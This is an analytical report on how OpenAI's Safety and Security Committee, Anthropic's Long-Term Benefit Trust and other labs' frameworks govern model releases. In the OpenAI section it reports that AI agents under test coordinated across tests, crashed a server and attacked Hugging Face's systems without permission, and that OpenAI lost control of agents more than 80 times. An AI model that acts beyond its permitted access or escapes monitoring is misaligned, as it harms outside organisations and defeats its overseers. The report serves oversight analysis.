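Delaware's terms are nearly the same, and Jennings attached them to a formal statement that she did not object to the deal. They include the mission-only rule, the power to halt a release, the separate chair and the second nonprofit-only director. Jennings also obtained advance notice of significant changes in governance. OpenAI therefore has to satisfy regulators in both the state where it operates and the state whose corporate law governs it. A new attorney general in one state could not release OpenAI from its promises to the other.

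None of these terms protects the committee's members. The memorandum named Kolter as the first chair but guaranteed no term of office, and it does not restrict who else can join or be removed from the SSC. OpenAI must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority, but changing its membership might be a less visible way to weaken it. Meta's privacy committee is better protected in this respect because the board cannot replace its members without a recommendation from other independent directors.

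### The delays Kolter described

Almost everything known about how the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many informal delays had followed requests for more data before the committee's final review. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that the company had not pushed back.

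Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has some effect on releases, because he gave it under oath. His reference to a final review suggests that models normally wait for the SSC. Models are not known to wait for any committee at Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because the committee can easily request another test and a manager would find it hard to refuse.

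It is much harder to tell whether the committee has ever stopped something important. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed before they came out. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. Blocking a model that Altman badly wanted to launch would be a better test, but there is no public record of the committee doing so.

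Astra, a model that OpenAI released in early September 2026, may be the closest thing to such a test. In August, the company had decided that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, the highest category in its safety framework. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model that capable. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could improve security. It is unclear whether the SSC or management ordered the pauses.

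According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which retells a TechCrunch report, the SSC has the final say on releases, including Astra's. The committee therefore presumably approved Astra, relying largely on its own judgment because the written standard was incomplete. Clause 11 is meant for this kind of decision. OpenAI has published no account of the committee's reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it demanded anything that management had not already offered.

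### What the committee knew in July 2026

Dates collected by Not For Private Gain show that the first warning signs appeared more than two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From May 12 | AI agents in separate tests communicate with one another; a team at OpenAI notices that month but does not grasp the significance |
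| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a test and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | The agents crash an internal server |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes testing after a patch |
| Between July 7 and 16 | The agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose models did it |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

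OpenAI realised its own models were involved only after Hugging Face went public, about a week after the attack. It later acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems had not been running on the tests. One employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

The public record does not show that anyone told the SSC about any of this before the attack. Judging by the advice of June 27, staff did not think the problem serious enough to stop a test, so they probably did not think it serious enough to report to a board committee either. If the company's own directors heard nothing, Kolter's right to see their papers would not have alerted him.

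The committee could have been informed and decided not to act, which would be worse. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the dates when it briefed the SSC. It has said that the committee will oversee the investigation into the incident. This is a sensible use of the committee, except that one of the things to investigate is whether the committee itself did its job. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation in August, but it was about the behaviour of the AI agents.

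Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, but those incidents were smaller and began with mistakes in setting up the tests. OpenAI's incident is more difficult for its board because staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier and had an opportunity to stop.

There were other lapses. OpenAI later told California that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Part-time directors cannot investigate 80 incidents, most of which may have been trivial. They need a rule for which incidents staff must report at once, and someone who works for the committee to review the rest. For example, the SSC could require staff to notify Kolter within a day whenever a model reaches the internet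 without permission, and to get the committee's approval before restarting the test. Clause 9 seems broad enough to allow that. If such a rule existed in June, it evidently failed.

### The same people on both boards

As of September 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The critics' main objection is that these nine have to supervise themselves.

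If the SSC ordered a halt and the company released the model anyway, the Foundation's strongest response would be to replace the company's directors with new ones, who could then dismiss the chief executive. This would take the votes of six of the Foundation's eleven directors, and all but Kolter and the newest director, Paul Christiano, also sit on the company's board. Even with both men's votes, at least four of the other nine would have to vote to remove themselves or fellow board members. If most of the nine cared more about the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless", as Not For Private Gain put it in 2025.

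Several directors also have a commercial interest in OpenAI's success. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are customers too. Not For Private Gain counts such ties for six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

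The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the SSC. The committee's members are legally barred from taking the money into account, but they may be tempted to because they know it would fund the Foundation's charitable work.

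OpenAI's defenders have a reasonable answer to the objection that its nonprofit and company boards share directors. Todor Markov, a former employee, told Obsolete that the directors' legal duty to the mission partly offsets the problem, because the attorneys general can enforce it. Shared directors also know the business, and a nonprofit board of outsiders might learn even less about what the company was doing. However, the chair's observation rights were supposed to keep the nonprofit board informed without the overlap. The memorandum's other remedy, annual training for directors on their separate duties, seems weak, particularly because the company's compliance officer helps to provide it.

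The objection about staff is harder to answer. Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026 and found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a nonprofit whose most important remaining power is to overrule the company on safety, though Taylor was answering a question about safety research and may have been speaking loosely.

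Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what "safety and security" covers, either. A model launch clearly qualifies. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the same question applies to decisions to restart a test, reorganise a safety team or dismiss a safety researcher. The mission-only rule applies only to decisions in this category, so a narrow definition would limit both the rule and the committee's authority. The unpublished contract and the 2024 resolution may settle the matter. OpenAI could answer the critics by releasing them, and they seem unlikely to contain commercial secrets.

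### Developments since September 2026

OpenAI appointed its second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, also joined the SSC. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, made during an uproar over safety.

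Christiano's appointment as a director suggests that OpenAI did not want a quiet committee. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the new director estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Christiano can understand the test results without management's help and is free to resign in public. It is less clear what one part-time member can achieve without staff, and Christiano suggested judging OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

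The committee also depends on OpenAI's employees to report problems, and some of them have reason to be nervous about doing so. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that their sudden dismissal had left colleagues afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers' account is disputed, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the SSC will hear less if staff believe that speaking up could get them fired.

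There is a similar dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed catastrophic risks from new models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI says that it remains. If the work has moved or shrunk, the committee may be getting less detailed reports than it did when Kolter testified.

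OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16), that four outside groups would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have the technical staff that the SSC appears to lack. The committee would benefit most if the groups reported to it directly, because Kolter and Christiano would then not have to rely on management's summary.

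OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards its mission, which the memorandum also requires, seems to be late. OpenAI had not published one by September, and there is no obvious sign of one since the deal's first anniversary on October 28. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI might say it has until the end of the year. The delay is unfortunate because the report would be a natural place to explain what the SSC did about Hugging Face.

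The attorneys general have moved from negotiating with OpenAI to investigating it. In August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told Altman to preserve records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). California served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Delaware has also served a subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

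On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI and the Foundation, alleging that they had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, although the attack also raises questions about OpenAI's compliance with the memorandum. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. It also uses a Foundation director's published view against the Foundation, quoting a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that matches a sentence in Christiano's statement word for word. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

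OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its chief financial officer told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. A coalition that includes Economic Security California has asked Bonta to check, before the listing, whether the Foundation's board is independent enough, according to the Economic Security Project.

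A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation must approve any change that harms its Class N stock, and must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a material reduction in its rights. But each sale of new shares dilutes its ordinary stake, which Not For Private Gain estimates may already have fallen to about 22%. At that level, removing a director would take roughly 86% of the shares held by others, compared with 90% after the deal. A listing might also force OpenAI to disclose more about the SSC's contract, since companies must describe important governance arrangements to prospective investors, as Anthropic did before its own listing.

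## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power to choose directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) consists of outsiders with no stake in the company. The trustees choose most of its directors but have no known right to stop a model themselves, so they would have to get the board to do it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release, but most of the directors who would have to back it up also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

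### The 2023 design

Anthropic's investment documents from 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company had legal scholars and lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan, and it replaced the committee with the current trust when it closed its Series C funding round.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it created the trust because AI might do very great harm to the public. Unlike customers and suppliers, the public can't bargain with a company over the harm it causes. Company law makes directors answer to stockholders, even at a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, but stockholders bear only a small part of that harm. Anthropic intended the trust to address this problem as "a different kind of stockholder".

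Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust, which pursues a stated aim instead of holding property for named people, as most trusts do. Its aim is Anthropic's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. The five trustees own no Anthropic shares and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors.

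The trust could fill more board seats as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years in any case. The company argued that a young business works better with simple governance, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes. The same funding round also gave investors a director of their own.

The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to react through the directors they elected. An ordinary release might not require notice, because the company keeps the model and lets customers use it over the internet.

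Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. As an example of the trust's role, it described making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully instead of racing to be first to market, which is a job of choosing and supervising people. Anthropic never said that the trustees could veto a model, and critics who complain that they cannot are right.

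### A majority that lasted a few weeks

On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave directors it had chosen a majority on Anthropic's board, with four of the seven seats. The trust had already elected Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

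Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trust had still not filled the seat on October 7. Within weeks, therefore, the trust's directors were back to half of the board, three out of six. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model that summer and the other three had not, Dario Amodei would probably have decided.

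The trustees could have ended this situation at any time by electing a director. Either they did not expect to need a fourth vote soon, or they had trouble finding a suitable person. Both explanations suggest that the trust does not keep replacement directors ready, though neither is alarming by itself.

### The trustees and directors

This table lists the members of both bodies as of October 2026. It draws on *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the list of directors that loops compiled.

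| Person | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Trustee (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security; once advised Senator John McCain |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Chair of the US Federal Reserve, 2006 to 2014; Nobel laureate in economics |
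| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Harvard physicist; member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government |
| Vacant | Trustee | |
| Reed Hastings | Director elected by the trust; lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director elected by the trust | Former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director elected by the trust | Chief executive of Novartis |
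| Vacant on October 7 | Director elected by the trust | |
| Dario Amodei | Director | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Director; chairs the board | Co-founder and president |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director; elected by investors before the listing | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital |

Of the first five trustees, only Shah remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The trust appointed Bernanke in July 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and Stubbs in October. The remaining vacancy opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

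### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic's stock market listing closed on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its new share structure took effect around the same time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the structure "novel". It has five classes of common stock, three of which exist only to carry votes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
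|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called the Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
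| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Investors used to have a guaranteed seat, but the founders can now decide who fills it. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

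The single Class F share carries about 1.004 times as many votes as all the Class A shares combined (50.1 / 49.9), however many Class A shares the company issues. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares and would still control the general vote after doing so, whereas Larry Page and Sergey Brin could lose their majority at Alphabet by selling enough stock.

For now, the founders could cast 55% or more of the general vote if they all agreed, by combining the votes from the Class F share with those from their Class A shares. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of roughly 1.7 billion. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of the company.

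The seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, so public shareholders would decide the outcome of a serious quarrel among the founders.

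Anthropic's founders thus have much the same control over shareholder votes as Alphabet's and Meta's, but much less control over the board. Page and Brin can replace any Alphabet director, whereas Anthropic's founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove directors the trust elected. Those directors can therefore vote against Dario Amodei and keep their seats if the trustees support them.

The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (a Reuters report on the filing). Controlled companies can skip some of the usual requirements, including an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. It is slightly odd that a trust meant to be independent of management makes this possible. The committee presumably matters less for the trust's own seats,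 because the trustees can fill those with whomever they like.

The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic, since its own share has no expiry date. But the board will also split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to resist takeovers, because a hostile buyer needed at least two annual elections to win a majority.

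A staggered board could also make it harder for the trustees to replace directors. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and disagreeing with the trustees about a model would not count. The prospectus describes the trust as generally able to remove its directors. If the certificate does not preserve that right after the founders leave, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director.

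Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to the Reuters report.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both of them, and neither works for Anthropic. The committee's name suggests that it deals with dangerous models much more directly than Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee does. Neither member has a background in AI safety, but Narasimhan runs a drug company, where managers are used to holding back a product until the test results are good enough.

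The committee has no obvious public charter, so it is less clear what the two of them can do. The Reuters report names the members but does not mention any right to delay a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board.

If Anthropic's committee could halt a release, the company would have good reason to say so, because OpenAI has a committee with that power and Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company. Anthropic has not said so, which is some evidence that the committee only reviews and advises. Listed companies normally publish the charters of their main committees, so a charter may well show whether the committee has this power before the first annual meeting.

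### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can break into widely used software. Management plans to release it in ten days, but the trustees think the release should wait six weeks for better safeguards. All seven board seats are filled, four of them by directors the trust elected. The other three directors support management.

The trustees would first give Anthropic's leaders their opinion, since their role already includes advising on major decisions. This takes a day or two, and nobody can prevent it. Management can ignore the advice, but it knows that the trust elects most of the board, and it would not want to explain to the press why the trustees had objected. If the trust ever changes a release, it will probably do so at this stage, and outsiders may never hear about it.

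If advice fails, the trustees can ask the four directors they elected to hold a board meeting. A vote of four to three would delay the model without removing any directors. But if one of the four voted against the delay, it would fail. The trustees cannot tell the four how to vote, because directors have to use their own judgment, and one of them might honestly conclude that the existing safeguards are good enough.

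In that case the trustees could replace the doubter. The trust is the only holder of the Class T share, so it may not need a shareholder meeting with weeks of notice. Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent unless the certificate of incorporation forbids it, and signing one would take an afternoon once the trustees agreed. Reaching agreement could be harder, because four trustees can split two against two and Anthropic has not made clear how many of them must support a removal.

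The trustees would also need a replacement director who could start at once. Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four months, even though nobody was contesting it. A new director would join mid-dispute, know little about the model, and depend on briefings from the managers whose plan the trustees wanted to stop. The director might reasonably ask for two weeks to read the test results, but the model would be released before then.

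With the fourth vote, the board could order Amodei to delay the release, and dismiss him if he refused. He would stay on as a director, because the trust cannot remove the founders' three choices, and he would keep his part in the Class F share. His sister would still chair the board until the directors chose somebody else. The new majority might then find that the staff would not work for them, the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023.

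The times in this table are estimates.

| Step | Time needed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees advise management | One or two days | Nobody can prevent the advice, but management can ignore it |
| The trust's four directors vote for a delay | Two to five days | Any one of the four |
| The trust replaces an unwilling director | A week at best, more likely a month or more | Trustees who disagree, or a lack of willing candidates |
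| The new majority orders the delay | A few days to a few weeks | The new director |
| The board dismisses the chief executive | A day, once it has the votes | Any one of the four, or employees who threaten to leave |

Only the advice and the first board vote fit comfortably into ten days. If the trustees have to replace even one director, Anthropic will probably release the model first. Because Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, a new majority could still have the model withdrawn or restricted. By then, customers and anyone who wanted to break into software would have been using it for weeks.

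A direct power to halt a release makes most of these steps unnecessary. OpenAI's committee can require a delay without persuading the company's directors. At Anthropic, as far as outsiders can tell, a model is released unless several people act quickly and all agree to stop it.

The trust is better suited to a slower problem. If a chief executive took slightly too much risk with every model for two years, the trustees would have time to find new directors, who could replace the chief executive. OpenAI's committee could only delay one model after another and hope that the Foundation's board would eventually act. Anthropic could have both kinds of protection, because its board could resolve at any time that no model above a certain capability level may be released until Narasimhan and Liddell approve it.

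### Whether the founders can override the trust

Anthropic has never promised that the trust will keep its powers once it starts using them. The 2023 design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities rose as the trust gained seats.

For three years the main worry was about investors. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. The mechanism was hard to find. In October, loops reported that the certificate contained no clause for overriding the trust and allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust agreed. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust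 agreement, which was not public.

Since the listing, outside shareholders have held at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can no longer reach a majority, let alone a supermajority, without the founders. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares. An activist investor who wanted to abolish the trust to speed up releases would have to persuade the founders.

The worry now is about the founders, who Mowshowitz thinks can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Other descriptions of the employees' Class E stock seem consistent with this. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would have tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections. If changing the trust's powers requires both the founders and the employees to agree,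 Class E also protects the trust from the founders acting alone.

Stokel-Walker found that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties. This is broadly consistent with Mowshowitz, because an override can be difficult in ordinary times but easy in a crisis, when the parties who must agree are all angry about the same thing.

A fight over the chief executive would be that sort of crisis. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff sided with Sam Altman within days of his dismissal. Anthropic's employees work for the company's seven founders, many employees own shares, and few can know the trustees well. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a single model, the founders might well win the employees' vote. They would then have a legal way to overturn the decision, whereas Altman's supporters could do so only by threatening to quit.

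That outcome is not certain. Some people joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they might support trustees who could show them a frightening test result. OpenAI's directors never gave their staff a reason like that to support them. Also, if an override takes two months, the trustees could lose their powers and still get the six weeks they wanted.

There is a decent case for some override. The trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, so without an override the company would have no easy way to correct them if they became foolish or fell under the influence of a competitor or a government. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment. The risk is that the founders and employees use the override to win an argument about a particular release. A waiting period of about six months would largely prevent that while still allowing a bad trust to be corrected. It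 is unclear whether Anthropic has such a waiting period.

### Secrecy, expertise and a thin record

Some of this uncertainty exists because Anthropic kept the main documents private. When loops wrote in October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The trust appeared to be a party to the voting agreement, which could in principle have required it to choose particular directors. loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought the listing might lead to their release.

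The prospectus partly answers the complaint. It has sections on the governance structure and its risks, and securities law penalises companies that mislead investors in a prospectus. But a summary for investors is a poor substitute for the agreement itself, since the example above depends on details such as how many trustees must vote to remove a director. Publishing the full text would do Anthropic little harm, as the trust holds one share with no economic value and is unlikely to have trade secrets.

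The trustees' mix of expertise is a more serious weakness. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the membership supports that view. The prospectus says the trust is meant to have trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke cover the last three quite well. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although in 2023 the trust included Christiano, who had spent years on the subject.

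Because the trustees mostly choose directors, they may not need to be able to interpret a safety test. Stubbs has spent a career judging whether measurements support surprising conclusions, and Bernanke has managed a crisis in which private firms endangered everyone else. But the trustees do need to recognise when a director lacks the knowledge to do the job, and none of the directors they have elected is an AI safety specialist either. If management wrongly told Narasimhan and Liddell that a model was safe, and they repeated this to the trustees, it is not clear that any of them could spot the mistake. The trust could add safety expertise fairly quickly, since it has an empty seat of its own and had an empty board seat to fill in October.

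Frazier called the selection of five trustees for such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees own no shares, which removes the most obvious temptation, but Cuéllar's move points to another. A trustee who might later want a senior job at Anthropic has some reason not to annoy its executives, even if Cuéllar had no such thought. The trust could address this by barring trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave.

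There is no public record of the trust removing a director, opposing a release or disagreeing with management about anything important. This proves little so far, because the directors chosen by the trust first became a majority in April 2026 and lost that majority in May. The trust also advises management in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether its advice has improved any models.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. If the trustees thought management had released a model too early, they could use the commentary to tell the public without replacing anyone.

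## Who decides whether a model is released at each company

Executives normally decide whether to release a model at Anthropic, rather than the directors or the trustees who choose most of them. Executives mostly make this decision at the other four companies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework, including all five companies.

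The basic procedure is similar at all five companies. Staff test a new model before release and compare the results with capability levels the company set in advance. If the model is close to one of those levels, they test it more thoroughly, add safeguards and write up the case that the remaining risk is acceptable. A senior person then accepts or rejects that case. The companies differ in who that person is and in whether any board member sees the case first.

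The Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic rows in this table describe the frameworks those companies published in 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Company | Who runs the tests | Who recommends | Who decides | What directors do | Who can change the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Company staff, with outside experts as needed | Not stated | An unnamed "governance function" | Not mentioned | Not stated; unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |
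| Microsoft | Company staff | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No approval step | Management; the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes |
| Meta | Company staff, with outside experts where appropriate | Staff who assess the model | Senior managers | No approval step | Management; no named approver |
| OpenAI | Company staff, with outside testers for some models | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The SSC can review, delay or halt a release | The chief executive or a delegate |
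| Anthropic | Company staff, with some outside testers | Staff who assess the model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Hear of the decision before release if the model needs stronger safeguards | The board, after consulting the trust |

### Google's unnamed decision-makers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) sets "critical capability levels" for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyber attacks, for manipulating people and for speeding up AI research. Alert thresholds slightly below these levels give staff some warning. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for models that could do significant but not severe harm.

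Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before releasing it outside the company. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that their safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google then releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

Google DeepMind's framework does not identify who decides whether a model is released. Its three-sentence governance section mentions "escalation procedures" without specifying who makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review that is favorable about much of the update, calls the section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

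The framework does not mention Alphabet's board. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to it, and these could include the board's Risk and Compliance Committee (RCC) or consist entirely of managers. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to tell the relevant government authorities, but the framework has no provision for telling directors. The RCC's charter does not refer to the framework, and neither document calls for managers to report bad test results to the committee's chair, Roger Ferguson.

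Google used to be more specific. Version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) published that February, named three bodies as examples of who could approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. These were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, all of them internal councils rather than board committees. They may well still do this work. Leaving out their names lets Google reorganise them without rewriting the framework, but it also prevents outsiders, and directors new to the subject, from checking whether the right people approved a model.

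Whoever decides at Google has a lot of discretion. They may consider whether another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add little to the danger. This is reasonable for any one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, but it requires OpenAI to announce that it is lowering its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the other developer's.

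Under Google's framework, the governance function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate AI research, when the model might be able to undermine human control. This could catch some dangers that a rule about public releases would miss. It is less clear whether a safety test counts as a deployment. This matters because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

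### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI explains its procedure in much more detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group examines reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate, then makes "all final decisions".

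The advisory group is not very independent of the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can make decisions without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. However, employees can generally request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for a chief executive to overrule the group quietly.

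The framework gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not updated the framework since its restructuring, so the framework does not mention the SSC's right to require safeguards or stop a release. A manager who followed it might think that Sam Altman has the final say unless the board steps in. OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware should override an internal policy, but a manager preparing a launch is more likely to have read the policy than the commitments.

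The chief executive or a delegate also approves changes to the Preparedness Framework, on the advisory group's recommendation. The same person can therefore both accept a model's risk and loosen the standard used to judge it. The SSC can halt a model that meets the company's thresholds, which helps protect against this.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), mainly to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. It covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The details of who approves a release remain in the older framework. When OpenAI makes material changes to the new framework, it must present them to the SSC "for oversight", and must publish them within 30 days with its reasons. The SSC therefore has a right to be told about these changes but not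 to approve them.

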